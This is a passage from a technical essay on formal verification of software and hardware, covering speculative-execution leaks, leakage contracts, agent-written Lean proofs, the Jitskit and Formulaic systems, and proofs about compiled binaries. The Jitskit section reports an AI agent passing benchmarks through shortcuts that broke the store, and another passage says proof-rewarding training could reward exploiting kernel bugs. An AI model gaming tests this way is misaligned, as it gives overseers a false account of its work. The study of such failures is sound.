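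Thompson proposed scoring each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. RESOLVE does something similar for GPU code by delaying some threads. Both methods make accidental dependence less likely, but neither can cover every combination of conditions, as Thompson acknowledged for the chips.

### Leaks that processor designers created for speed

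Processor designers also add effects that software proofs leave out. An instruction set defines what each instruction does to registers and memory, but not how long it takes, and designers use that freedom to make processors faster. Proofs about a program's outputs remain valid, but a proof that code is constant-time assumes that an attacker learns at most which branches the program takes and which memory addresses it accesses.

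Speculative execution breaks that assumption. Here is a simplified version of the standard example of Spectre, a family of attacks that became public in 2018:

```
if y < length of A:
    x = A[y]
    z = B[x]
```

If *y* is too large, the program skips both reads. But the processor may predict the result of the test before it is ready, and perform both reads in the meantime. The first can fetch a secret stored beyond the end of `A`, and the second then accesses an address that depends on the secret. When the processor detects that the prediction was wrong, it restores the registers and main memory, but not all of the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. An attacker who can measure which later reads are fast may learn which part of `B` is in the cache, and so learn about the secret. Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues write in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation*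 (2020) that this vulnerability affects all modern general-purpose processors.

GoFetch exploits a different optimisation. A prefetcher loads data into the cache before the program requests it. Some prefetchers also check values already in memory and, if a value resembles an address, fetch whatever is stored there. Chen, Wang and colleagues explain in *GoFetch* that these prefetchers turn program data into addresses even when the program never uses a secret as an address. The *GoFetch* website reports that many Apple processors have such prefetchers, and that the researchers extracted keys from constant-time code in four cryptographic implementations, including those of Kyber and Dilithium, two schemes designed to resist quantum computers.

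Neither attack shows an error in the reasoning of a constant-time proof. The program's own branches and addresses are the same for every secret, but the processor also accesses other addresses. Like the caller of `pick`, the software relied on something that the contract, here the instruction set, never guaranteed.

### Contracts that state what a processor may leak

The remedy that Guarnieri and colleagues propose is to add the missing fact to the contract. A hardware-software contract lists what a processor may reveal as it runs each instruction. Write contract(p, s) for the list that program *p* produces from starting state *s*, and hardware(p, s) for everything an attacker can observe. A processor satisfies the contract if, for every program and every pair of starting states,

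contract(p, s₁) = contract(p, s₂)  ⇒  hardware(p, s₁) = hardware(p, s₂).

Programmers then only have to show that their program's contract list does not depend on its secrets. If the processor satisfies the contract, the attacker's observations don't depend on those secrets either. Each side can write its proof without knowing the details of the other.

Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, gives the example of a processor that takes 32 cycles for a division, or one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. A contract that reveals only the number being divided is false for this processor, because dividing 0 by 0 and dividing 0 by 42 reveal the same number but take 1 and 32 cycles. A contract that reveals the divisor is true, but forbids more than necessary. The most precise contract reveals only whether the divisor is one of those two values, and would allow a program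 to divide by a secret that is always at least 2.

For speculation, a contract also has to specify whether leaks can occur on paths that the processor takes by mistake. Guarnieri and colleagues compare several possibilities:

| What the contract allows to leak | Processors that satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Branches and addresses on the correct path | Simple processors without speculation |
| Branches and addresses on correct and mistaken paths | Speculative processors, with or without the protections studied |
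| Branches, addresses and all loaded values on the correct path | Speculative processors with the protections studied |

The protections either delay memory reads until the processor has confirmed they are needed, or delay operations that depend on speculatively loaded data. They work well for a sandbox, such as a browser running untrusted code, because data that the code never loads on the correct execution path stays hidden. But they do not make ordinary constant-time code safe. A cryptographic program has to load its key on the correct path, and the last contract in the table allows any value loaded there to leak. The program therefore needs further checks, or instructions that block speculation.

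A prefetcher like the one in GoFetch would need an even weaker contract, because it can reveal values in memory that the program never uses as addresses. Ordinary constant-time code would not be secure under such a contract, but programmers who read it would at least have learned of the problem before the attack.

### LeaVe: checking a processor against its contract

Someone must still prove that a processor satisfies its contract. *Specification and Verification of Side-channel Security for Open-source Processors via Leakage Contracts* (Wang, Mohr et al., 2023) presents LeaVe, the first tool to do this for processors described in RTL. The proofs assume an attacker who sees the cycles in which instructions finish.

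1. LeaVe puts two copies of the processor into one circuit. They may hold different data, but their internal components, such as pipeline registers, start with the same contents.
2. It assumes that the two copies produce the same contract observations. If one copy finishes an instruction first, it waits for the other.
3. It guesses that every register and wire has the same value in both copies. A solver looks for counterexamples, and LeaVe drops the guesses they refute until the rest form an invariant.
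4. It checks that this invariant forces both copies to finish their instructions in the same cycles.

Checking the contract directly would also require a proof that the processor computes the right results. Wang and colleagues prove a theorem that lets LeaVe check only for leaks while other tools check correctness. For a simple two-stage processor, this reduced verification time from 33 hours to under two.

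The proofs cover three open-source designs, DarkRISCV, Sodor and Ibex, in several versions. The most complex took just under 25 hours. DarkRISCV satisfied a strong contract that allows only the position in the program and the instruction there to leak. Ibex is a production-quality processor, but all three are small designs that execute instructions in order.

The proofs assume that no interrupts or exceptions occur, that debug mode is off, and that the processor runs only legal, unprivileged instructions. LeaVe also accepts without proof any facts that users supply about the correct operation of a single copy of the processor. The proofs don't cover an attacker who can measure power use, though Reineke mentions separate work that verified Ibex against power attacks.

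*RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024) presents another method. According to Reineke, it has verified a simple processor that executes instructions out of order, but current techniques do not scale to complex commercial processors. The designs of commercial processors are also secret, so outside researchers can only test finished chips. They run a program on pairs of inputs that a contract treats as identical and look for differences in the cache. These tests have found previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors, but they can't show that none remain.

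Intel and Arm now offer modes in which certain instructions take the same time whatever data they process. The manufacturers' guarantees don't rule out timing differences caused by speculation. Reineke says that how to state these guarantees precisely is an open research question.

### Dickson and Omohundro on proofs about physical systems

In 2024, Andrew Dickson and Steve Omohundro debated how far this kind of modelling can go. Omohundro and Max Tegmark had proposed protecting people from dangerous AI with machines that carry proofs of safety, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Dickson replied that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that engineers have only approximate models of the physical world.

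Dickson cites the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in its software, but nobody proved that it would land, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the computer. Harder cases need models that don't exist. Predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person might require simulating trillions of cells for years, whereas a leading simulation from 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Even a good model needs accurate data about the starting conditions. Someone who receives a machine with a proof must also establish that its wires and transistors match those in the proof.

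Omohundro answered that engineers can design new systems so that proofs are possible, and do not have to verify existing ones. The basic laws of physics for everyday conditions are known, each engineering discipline has models that build on them, and researchers are starting to write these models in proof assistants such as Lean. He also aimed mainly to secure infrastructure, a narrower goal than predicting what a virus does to a body. For example, a proof could show that a specified class of attackers cannot extract a cryptographic key.

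Digital chips support Omohundro's point about design. Their physics is as complicated as that of Thompson's circuit, but clocks and safety margins make a simple model reliable enough for billions of transistors. Spectre and GoFetch support Dickson, because they affected carefully designed systems and the model of the attacker left out something important. Dickson's case is much stronger for a virus or a human body, which nobody designed to be predictable.

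Omohundro also expected AI systems to make proofs much easier to produce, and agents have since verified compilers, which supports that prediction. Dickson had already accepted that AI would probably help with proofs, but doubted that it would soon supply the models. LeaVe, for example, finds most of its invariants automatically, but a person has to specify what the attacker can observe.

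## Optimisers that supply a proof or a cross-layer contract

An optimiser can safely use a fact from the other side of an abstraction boundary if someone proves that the resulting change is correct, or if the contract states the fact. Both options used to take too much human work for ordinary software. Two projects from October 2026 give much of that work to AI agents. Ye and colleagues, at Berkeley and Amazon, require an agent to prove that each rewrite is equivalent to the code it replaces. Formulaic, a system for designing AI chips together with their software, has an agent write the conditions under which a family of designs is correct. A solver then searches only designs that meet those conditions.

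### Proving that each rewrite equals the original

Ye and colleagues give an agent a function f and ask for a faster function f′ together with a proof π that the two are equal. The task is to

minimise t(f′)  subject to  π : f = f′,

where t is the running time on a fixed workload and the second part means that π is a proof of the equation. STOKE had a similar goal, but its solver could handle only short pieces of code without loops. An agent can replace the whole algorithm, provided it can also prove the new one correct.

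Using the existing function f as the specification means nobody has to write one. Written specifications often leave things out, and an agent could satisfy an incomplete one while dropping some of the program's behaviour. The drawback is that f′ must also reproduce any bugs in f.

The programs have to be in Lean, which is a programming language as well as a proof assistant. (Trivet, in which Liao and colleagues had a model prove LLVM transformations, uses Lean only for the proofs.) An automatic check copies each rewrite into a fresh copy of the code and confirms four things:

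- The existing code is unchanged, byte for byte, and still builds with the replacement.
- The proof has no gaps and uses only Lean's three standard axioms.
- The new function does not substitute separately compiled code for the definition in the proof.
- Lean's kernel checks every step of the proof, without relying on the results of running compiled code.

One of the rewritten functions finds the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list, which is the most elements one can keep, in order, so that each is larger than the one before. The original tries both keeping and skipping each element, so on an increasing list of *n* numbers it explores 2ⁿ possibilities. The agent's version works backwards from the end of the list. For each position *i* it records L(i), the length of the longest such subsequence that starts there:

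L(i) = 1 + the largest L(j) among later elements greater than element i.

For the list 2, 5, 3, 4, this gives L = 1 for the 4, then 2 for the 3, 1 for the 5 and 3 for the 2, so the answer is 3. The work grows with *n*² instead of 2ⁿ, and the new version ran 4,468 times as fast on the benchmark's inputs.

The proof was harder than the rewrite because the original has no table and tracks only the remaining list and the last element kept. The agent therefore proved a lemma that, for every remaining list and every last element *p*, the largest L among elements greater than *p* is the number the original would return. Induction on the list covers both keeping and skipping the next element.

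The agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, found a faster proved version for 156 of the 189 functions in Verina, a benchmark of small Lean programs. The geometric mean speedup was 1.851×, but the median was 1.117×, and 38 functions became more than twice as fast. The largest gains, up to 128,292×, came from using a formula in place of a loop that adds up numbers. Verina's functions are easy to speed up because they were written to put correctness ahead of speed.

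A proof of equality can still depend on the body of another function. Suppose `pick` and its caller are Lean functions, and the agent deletes the caller's odd branch. The proof may use the definition of `pick`, which returns only even numbers, so Lean should accept it even if the contract of `pick` allows odd numbers. The original caller and the proof stay in the code, and the compiler uses the new caller because of that proof. If someone later changes `pick` so that it can return 7, the two callers are no longer equal. Lean should then reject the proof at the next build, so the programmer gets an error message instead of a program that prints "even" for 7. The method is not fully modular, because a change to one function can break proofs about others. Ye and colleagues leave open how well agents could repair such proofs as software changes.

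### Applications ported from C, C++, Go and Rust

Few real applications are written in Lean, so Ye and colleagues built AQUEDUCT, a set of agents that translates existing programs into it. Three agents port each program using different strategies. Other agents write tests, focusing on untested code and on inputs for which the three ports produce different results. An ordinary program then selects the port that best matches the original, and further agents repair its remaining failures.

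Ye and colleagues ported 40 programs, the largest with 1.5 million lines, and ran them on tests that no agent had seen. The ports passed 87.7% of the 18,642 tests that the originals passed, compared with 68.2% for ports by a single agent. The port of the archive program 7zip passed only 62.7%.

The agents then optimised 17 of these ports and produced 92 faster functions, each with a proof. The geometric mean speedup was 1.864× for the functions but 1.120× for complete applications, measured in 51 typical uses, four of which did not get faster. As with the GPU kernels, the gain is smaller for complete applications because the rest of each program runs unchanged.

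The proofs connect each optimised port to its unoptimised version. Only tests connect that unoptimised version to the original program, so someone who replaced a C program with its optimised Lean port would have no proof that the two agree. When Ye and colleagues planted 190 faults in the original programs, AQUEDUCT's tests caught 53% of them.

They would also have a much slower program, because the optimised ports ran at 0.148 times the speed of the originals and so took nearly seven times as long. The study shows that agents can optimise and prove code from real applications, but it does not yet give users of those applications a reason to switch. One possible remedy is Aeneas, a tool that translates part of Rust into Lean functions. An agent could rewrite the Rust code and prove that the Lean translations of the old and new versions are equal, and users would still run the fast Rust program.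 Aeneas's translation would then be part of the trusted base.

That base already includes Lean's compiler and runtime. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a test of lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. A Claude agent ran the library on over 105 million generated inputs. It found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it found a crash in the archive reader, which nobody had verified, and a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime. To read *n* bytes, the runtime allocated *n* + 24 bytes. If *n* was 2⁶⁴ − 1, this sum wrapped round to 23, so the runtime could write far past the end of the buffer. *Lean 4.29.1* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) records the fix in April.

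In July, Lean's developers fixed two bugs in the kernel. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) and *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), each bug let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. An agent is unlikely to exploit such a bug by accident, but GPT-5.6 Sol helped find one of them, and training that rewards accepted proofs could also reward exploits. Running a second, independent checker reduces the risk, although one demonstration exploited separate bugs in both checkers at once.

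### Fast code for inputs that meet a condition

Ye and colleagues required every rewrite to be correct on all inputs, but they also describe how an agent could specialise code without giving up the proof. The agent chooses a condition P that a program can test, writes a fast function g, and proves

for every x:  P(x) ⇒ f(x) = g(x).

The new function h runs g when P holds and the original otherwise:

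```
h(x) = if P(x) then g(x) else f(x)
```

Then h = f on every input, so h can replace f anywhere. The price is a test of P on every call. If the test takes time c and a share q of calls satisfies P, the change saves time only when

c < q · (time of f − time of g).

A condition that is quick to check can be worth testing even if it seldom holds. In one of the ported programs, the agent changed a function that computes powers of ten to return immediately when the exponent is zero, a check that takes one comparison. If a condition is slow to check, the check can cancel the gain. Suppose f looks for a number in an array of a million entries by scanning it, and g uses binary search, which takes about 20 comparisons but needs a sorted array. Checking that the array is sorted takes 999,999 comparisons, about as many as a full scan.

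If the callers guarantee P, the program can drop the test and use g alone. P then becomes a precondition in the contract, and every caller, including any added later, has to satisfy it. In Lean, g can require a proof of P as an extra argument, so a caller without one does not compile. C has no such mechanism, and a precondition written in a comment is easy to miss.

For the caller of `pick`, P is "*n* is even". Testing P takes as long as the test the optimiser deleted, so the deletion saves time only if `pick`'s contract guarantees even numbers.

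### Jitskit: specialising a whole system with tests alone

*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) presents Jitskit, a system that takes specialisation much further but relies on tests. Jitskit writes a complete key-value store, a database that stores and retrieves values by key. The user describes the hardware, the expected workload and the required properties. Agents then write and improve the store over 50 rounds, while an auditing agent looks for shortcuts and adds tests to block them.

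Using Claude Opus 4.7, Jitskit beat the best established system in the comparison on each of the 18 specifications, by up to 4.6×. A run typically cost $63. But some of Jitskit's largest apparent gains came from shortcuts that broke the store. In one run, the agent noticed that the benchmark computed each value from its key, so it stored only a short seed and recalculated the value on every read. This raised speed about sixfold and passed the tests.

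Another shortcut is an unproved version of the specialisation that Ye and colleagues describe. A key-value store normally uses a hash function to decide where to keep each key. The agent left this out and used the last bits of the key, which amounts to

slot = key mod N.

The test keys were consecutive whole numbers, so each had its own slot. But with N = 8 slots, keys 3 and 11 would share slot 3, and the store could return one key's value for the other. The auditing agent caught this by scrambling the keys. Switching to a real hash function reduced the store's speed by 17%.

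Liu and colleagues point out that the shortcut would be legitimate if the user really had such keys and said so in the workload description. The user would then be promising P, in the notation above. However, Jitskit doesn't prove that the store is correct when P holds, and a key that violates P might go undetected.

Testing can also miss rare faults. One version of the store gave three wrong answers in 675 million reads, and ten reviews of its code had missed the cause. Another drops a write if it cannot find a free slot within 64 attempts, with a code comment that this "should be extremely rare". None of the stores reclaims unused space, because storage never fills up during the 30-second benchmark. FASTER, one of the systems Jitskit beat, reclaims space continuously, so some of the measured speedup may come from leaving out necessary work.

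Liu and colleagues conclude that the hardest of these cases probably need some form of verification. Several of these researchers also worked on *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026), in which agents develop distributed systems and their proofs together, with feedback on speed. The paper reports implementations up to three times as fast as published verified ones.

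### Formulaic: a contract shared by a solver and a verifier

Ye and colleagues' method needs a new proof for each rewrite. Ding and Shang (2026), in *Learning to Formulate*, propose proving a whole family of designs at once. Their system, Formulaic, moves from a description of an AI model's calculations down to the details of the chip, and adds a few decisions at each step. Each step has a *template* with five parts:

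- the workloads, chips and other assumptions for which it is valid
- a new design element, such as a buffer in the chip's memory, and the choices available for it
- search constraints that limit those choices
- correctness conditions, with a program for the design, a map back to the less detailed description and an outline of the proof
- a cost formula for ranking designs

The agent writes the template, a verifier proves it, and a mathematical solver picks the cheapest design. For this to be safe, every design the solver may choose must meet the correctness conditions. If p stands for the workload and chip and x for the design, the rule is

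constraints(p, x) ⇒ preconditions(p, x).

The rule is necessary because the solver uses only the constraints and the cost formula. Removing synchronisation usually makes code faster, so an unsafe design that the constraints allow may well have the lowest cost. The preconditions must also be strong enough to prove the whole family correct, and the constraints must allow at least one design. Once someone has proved these facts for a template, checking a design takes about 25 milliseconds.

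### The buffer rule P ≤ S − 2 + β

Ding and Shang's main example is matrix multiplication on a GPU. The program copies the matrices into fast on-chip memory one tile at a time. This memory has S slots, and tile *u* goes into slot *u* mod S. So that the processor doesn't have to wait for data, the program loads each tile P phases before it needs it. In phase *p*, every warp runs these steps:

```
load tile p+P into slot (p+P) mod S
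wait for all warps               (leading barrier)
compute with tile p
wait for all warps if β = 1      (trailing barrier)
```

A fast warp could overwrite a tile that a slow warp is still using. Tile *p* + P replaces tile *p* + P − S, so every warp must finish with the older tile first.

Suppose there is no trailing barrier. When a fast warp starts phase *p*, a slow one may still be computing in phase *p* − 1. The last barrier they both passed guarantees only that all warps have finished phase *p* − 2. The older tile must therefore satisfy *p* + P − S ≤ *p* − 2, which gives P ≤ S − 2. With a trailing barrier, all warps have also finished phase *p* − 1, which gives P ≤ S − 1. Setting β to 1 when the trailing barrier is present and 0 when it is absent combines the two cases:

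P ≤ S − 2 + β.

With two slots, P = 1 and no trailing barrier, the rule would require 1 ≤ 0, so the design is unsafe. In phase 3, a fast warp loads tile 4 into slot 0 while a slow warp may still need tile 2 from the same slot. If it does, the slow warp multiplies part of one matrix's tile 2 by part of the other's tile 4, and the answer is wrong.

Adding the trailing barrier makes the condition 1 ≤ 1, so the design becomes safe. Adding a third slot also makes it safe, because tile 4 then goes into slot 1 and replaces tile 1, which every warp has finished using.

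| Slots | Largest safe P without the trailing barrier | Largest safe P with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |

An automatic checker tested 24 combinations of S, P and β, and the rule accepted exactly the safe ones. The checker modelled only two warps and five phases, but the argument above does not depend on the number of warps.

Ding and Shang also tried incorrect versions of the rule. When they weakened it to P ≤ S − 1, whether or not the barrier was present, the solver chose the unsafe two-slot design for all three matrix sizes they tested, and the verifier rejected it. Always requiring the trailing barrier made the rule too strict. The resulting designs were safe but up to 1.34% slower by the cost formula's estimate.

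With the correct rule, the solver always chose three slots and no trailing barrier, so it spent memory to save waiting time. For matrices of 1,000 by 1,000, it also chose tiles that fill the available memory exactly:

3 slots × 4 bytes × (128·32 + 32·128) = 98,304 bytes, or 96 KiB.

Here the software's design depends directly on how much memory the chip has. If the chip's designers can still change that amount, the solver can choose it too.

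### Designing the chip and its software together

Ding and Shang tested this idea in a simulator of Ventus, an open-source GPU, running a small language model. They limited the chip's area and compared changing only the software, only the chip, or both. The figures are cycles relative to the original design, so lower is better:

| Task | Software only | Chip only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompt | 0.758 | 0.440 | 0.377 |
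| Generating text | 0.934 | 0.454 | 0.428 |

Ding and Shang emphasise the fall from 0.934 to 0.428, a 2.2× speedup over changing only the software, but most of that speedup comes from the better chip. Compared with changing only the chip, joint design saved a further 6% when generating text and 14% when reading the prompt. They estimated the results for longer prompts from shorter simulations.

A separate study with its own starting chip shows more clearly how fixed boundaries can hide a better design. Calculating in larger, 64-by-64 tiles needs more registers than that chip can readily supply, so software tuned for the chip would not use tiles of that size. Adding registers alone looks wasteful because the existing tiles cannot use them. When the solver could change the tile, registers and cache together, the best design used the large tile and ran 2.93 times as fast as the starting design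 on its slowest task. Ding and Shang chose which decisions to open to change, so the agent did not discover this combination itself.

The quality of the solver's choices depends on how accurately its formula predicts performance. In another study, the formula predicted that nine designs would need about a third of the original cycles, but full simulation showed that they needed 79–90%. The chips the solver chose for one language model took three to over five times as many cycles as the baseline on two other models. Unlike a specialised program, which can fall back on general code when the workload changes, a finished chip has a fixed number of registers.

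### Which of Formulaic's designs have proofs

Formulaic's proofs cover two hand-written examples, the buffer template and a matrix multiplication with five refinement steps. The agent-written templates, which produced programs for Nvidia's GB10 chip, have numerical tests but no proofs. Those programs ran complete layers of an 8-billion-parameter language model 1.075 times as fast as SGLang, a widely used system for serving such models. For a different kind of model, the agent's text-generation code passed its tests on a group of four layers but failed a check on all 40, much like the GPU kernels that failed only when combined.

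The chip design, GPU programming and proof experiments were separate studies. Nobody has yet run the whole process on one design, with an agent writing a template, a verifier proving it and a solver using it to choose both chip and software.

The proof experiments do show that reusing proofs can speed up repeated checking. Formulaic records which facts each proof depends on, and after a change it rechecks only the proofs that the change could affect. On the five-step matrix multiplication, this cut the number of solver queries from 92 to 27 and made checking 2.51 times as fast. This example favours reuse because each new step leaves the earlier ones unchanged.

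On seven real edits by an agent, the speedup was 1.25×. Each edit changed a large part of the program that many proofs depended on, so keeping only the unaffected proofs gave a speedup of 1.02×. Most of the saving came from recognising individual solver queries that had not changed. Over a history of 59 versions, the checker proved 45 and could not settle the other 14.

### What each method gives up

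Ye and colleagues' equations cover functions whose behaviour Lean defines. Lean doesn't define the effects of reading a file or calling a C library, so their agents optimised only functions without such effects. Ye and colleagues suggest treating a program as a function from the responses it receives to the requests it sends. Strict equality would then forbid even harmless changes, such as replacing ten small writes with one large one, unless someone decided which differences matter. Formulaic's lower steps assume that the hardware serves every waiting request within a limited time.

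The strict equality that Ye and colleagues require rules out reordering a floating-point sum if the last digit might change, which would exclude many of the fastest GPU kernels. Formulaic's proofs instead treat each product as a symbol and check that every output contains the right products exactly once. Like RESOLVE's proofs, they allow any order of addition but leave rounding errors to numerical tests. Ye and colleagues could replace equality with a tolerance, but a loose tolerance could let an agent drop behaviour that callers need.

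Neither kind of proof covers running time, so timing leaks remain possible. For example, one of the Verina rewrites looks for an element that makes up more than half of a list and stops as soon as its count passes half, so its running time depends on the list's contents. The proofs don't guarantee that a rewrite is faster, either. Ye and colleagues mention work that uses Lean to prove bounds on the number of steps an algorithm takes, but an algorithm with a better bound can still be slower in practice.

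Changing shared data types could bring larger gains than rewriting one function at a time, but such changes are harder to prove correct. An agent can replace a list with an array inside one function and still prove that the result is the same. One such rewrite ran 125 times as fast as the original. But if several modules pass the list to one another, replacing it with an array also changes the functions' types, so f = f′ can no longer be stated. The agent would have to define which array represents which list and prove that every affected module respects that relation. Formulaic's templates already include such a map, which lets them rearrange data across layers, but someone has to write and prove a new map for each new kind of rearrangement.

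## Verifying the finished binary instead of its modules

Engineers can also let an optimiser cross every abstraction boundary and then prove a theorem about the machine code that comes out. The theorem has the form

for every input x:  run(binary, x) ∈ allowed,

where *binary* is the exact file that the computer will load and *run* follows a formal model of the processor. The proof does not depend on how a compiler, a person or a language model arrived at that file.

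In the current binary, `pick` returns only even numbers, and a proof about the whole binary can use that fact to verify the caller that lost its odd branch. If someone later replaces the body of `pick`, the bytes change and the theorem no longer applies. The caller is as fragile as before, but anyone who checks that the bytes match will not mistake the old theorem for a guarantee about the new program.

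### Removing the compiler and the source language from the trusted base

A proof about a C program applies to the machine code only if people also trust a formal definition of C and the tools that compile, assemble and link the program. Even CompCert's theorem does not cover assembling and linking. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) avoids relying on that definition and those tools by proving a theorem about the bytes of one compiled operating-system kernel. The kernel was built with GCC, but a bug in GCC could only produce a binary for which the proof fails, not make the theorem false.

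Keles (2026) adds in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that a processor's instructions are presumably simpler to model than a programming language, and that one model covers every language that compiles to them. Griffin, Dongol and Raad's IsaBIL framework handles binaries from C, C++ and Rust, even when the source code is unavailable. A researcher at zkSecurity has AI agents write RISC-V assembly directly, with proofs in Lean, so there is no compiler to trust.

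Disagreements about undefined behaviour also matter much less when verifying the finished binary. Poison and undef exist only inside the compiler, and the machine code already reflects how every pass treated them. If two passes treated them in incompatible ways and broke the program, the proof should fail.

This simplified RISC-V code reads byte *i* of a buffer with *n* bytes:

```
      bgeu i, n, skip     (if i ≥ n, go to skip)
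      add  p, buf, i      (p = buf + i)
      lbu  v, 0(p)        (load the byte at address p)
skip: ...
```

Suppose a function checks that *i* < *n* before it loads from buf + *i*. The check keeps the load inside the buffer, since the address is at most buf + *n* − 1. If an optimiser deletes the check because every caller already makes it, a proof of the function against its old contract would fail, because that contract allowed any *i*. A proof about the whole binary can instead use the callers' checks to establish that *i* < *n* whenever the program reaches the load.

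### How Anthropic and Theorem turned fuzz tests into theorems

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest project of this kind. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal-methods company, and used Claude to prove security properties of compiled code from 123 libraries in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzz-tests open-source software.

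A fuzz test is a small program that passes arbitrary bytes to a library. A fuzzing tool runs it on huge numbers of generated inputs and looks for crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes how the project turned 239 of these tests into theorems:

1. Model the test and its library as a single-threaded, statically linked RISC-V program, which means that the file contains all the library code it needs.
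2. State that for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion.
3. Have Claude write a proof of that statement.
4. Check the proof with the kernel of Rocq, the proof assistant used for CompCert.

Testing could never cover all the same inputs. Even an eight-byte input has 256⁸ possible values, and a fuzzer that tried a million per second would need over 580,000 years to run them all.

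The proofs total about 180 million lines. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives about 600,000 lines of proof for a binary with 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic said the work took a few weeks. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

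With existing tests, nobody had to write a specification for each library, and "the program does not crash" is easy to understand. But not crashing is a weak requirement. A decompression library that returned an empty file for every input would never crash, so an optimiser that deleted all the useful work could still satisfy the theorem. A test with an assertion gives a stronger theorem. If the test compresses data, decompresses it and asserts that the result equals the original, the proof also covers that equality.

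A bigger limitation is that each theorem is about a test program, not the library in general. An application that uses libexpat is a different binary. It may call functions the test never calls or pass arguments the test never produces, and its compiler may have inlined and rearranged the library's code differently. Each application therefore needs its own theorem, although some of the proof might carry over, whereas under compositional verification one proof of the library against its contract would serve every application.

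The conditions also exclude most real installations. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic acknowledging that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them dynamically with glibc, the usual Linux C library. A dynamically linked program loads its libraries when it starts, so a system update can change the code it runs without changing the program's own file. OpenNET also lists multithreading and abnormal hardware behaviour among the risks the proofs don't cover.

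### Zellic's proof for an x86 Linux program

In mid-September 2026, the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 started to do the same for x86. By the end of October they had a Lean model of single-threaded, statically linked x86 programs under Linux, and a proof that follows one such program from when Linux loads the file, through glibc's start-up code, memory allocation, input and output, until the program exits. Leip believes it is the first published proof of this kind for an x86 program that uses glibc.

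Anthropic's binaries used musl, a simpler C library. The two libraries' versions of `strcmp`, a function that compares two strings, show how much harder optimised code is to verify:

| | musl on RISC-V | glibc on x86 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 14 | 316 |
| Jumps | 4 | 45 |
| Return instructions | 1 | 12 |

glibc contains several versions of `strcmp` and chooses one when the program starts, according to the processor it finds. The version in the table uses AVX-512 instructions, which many x86 processors lack. Zellic's theorem therefore assumes one specific type of processor. On another machine the same file may run different instructions, and the theorem does not cover them. So even with a fixed file, the choice of code can depend on a fact about the layer below.

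The theorem guarantees that every run reaching `main` ends in a specified way. It allows a run to crash earlier, in glibc's start-up code, but limits what the program may do before crashing. It also assumes that Linux never refuses a request for memory and that no other process interferes. This guarantee is far weaker than what Anthropic and Theorem proved, but the processor and C library are much closer to what people use.

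### Proofs about a kernel and about Signal

The other two large projects prove more than the absence of crashes. Kaashoek and Zeldovich, at MIT, verified xv6, a small operating system with 6,657 lines of C and assembly, which compile to 8,725 instructions. With Claude Code writing most of the proofs, this took 102 days and about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, or roughly 180 lines per instruction. That is over five times the ratio in Anthropic's example, probably because xv6 runs on several cores at once and the theorem covers what the system does as well as what it avoids. For example, if a user types `echo hello world`, the console can print only `hello world` or one of a list of permitted errors. The project found 11 bugs in xv6.

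*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents verified machine code from `libsignal`, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging protocol. The theorems cover security properties such as forward secrecy, which protects past messages if someone later steals a key. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines of Lean. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the verified binary was a small test program for one-to-one messaging and did not include all of `libsignal`.

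| Project | What the theorems cover | Processor | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Theorem | No crashes in 239 test programs | RISC-V | One thread, static linking, inputs under 64 MB |
| Zellic and V12 | How complete runs of one program may end | x86 | One thread, static linking, one type of processor |
| Kaashoek and Zeldovich | The xv6 kernel and the console output of several commands | RISC-V | No guarantee of progress or of secrecy between processes |
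| Google DeepMind | Security properties of Signal | 64-bit ARM | Test program for one-to-one messaging |

### Whether the proofs are modular inside

Kaashoek and Zeldovich still divide the proof into parts, because nobody could follow 8,725 instructions running on eight cores as a single calculation. Every kernel function has its own specification and proof, and the proofs about programs such as `echo` rely on the specifications of the kernel's system calls.

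The division depends on separation logic, a way of reasoning about code that uses only part of the machine's memory and registers. Write {P} c {Q} to mean that if code *c* starts in a state satisfying P, it does nothing unsafe, and if it finishes, the state satisfies Q. Write P ∗ R to mean that P and R hold for separate parts of the machine. The central rule is

if {P} c {Q}, then {P ∗ R} c {Q ∗ R}.

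Suppose a function clears a 16-byte buffer, and its proof refers only to that buffer and a few registers. The frame rule then guarantees that whatever was true of the rest of memory stays true, so there is no need to examine it. When several cores share data, the proof includes an invariant for that data, and a core can take a lock to gain temporary control of it.

These internal specifications work like contracts, but people do not have to trust them or agree on them in advance. They are steps in the proof, so if one is wrong, the proof fails. An agent can also write them after the optimiser has finished. For the binary with the shortened caller, it could specify that `pick` returns an even number, prove this from the current machine code, and use it in the proof about the caller.

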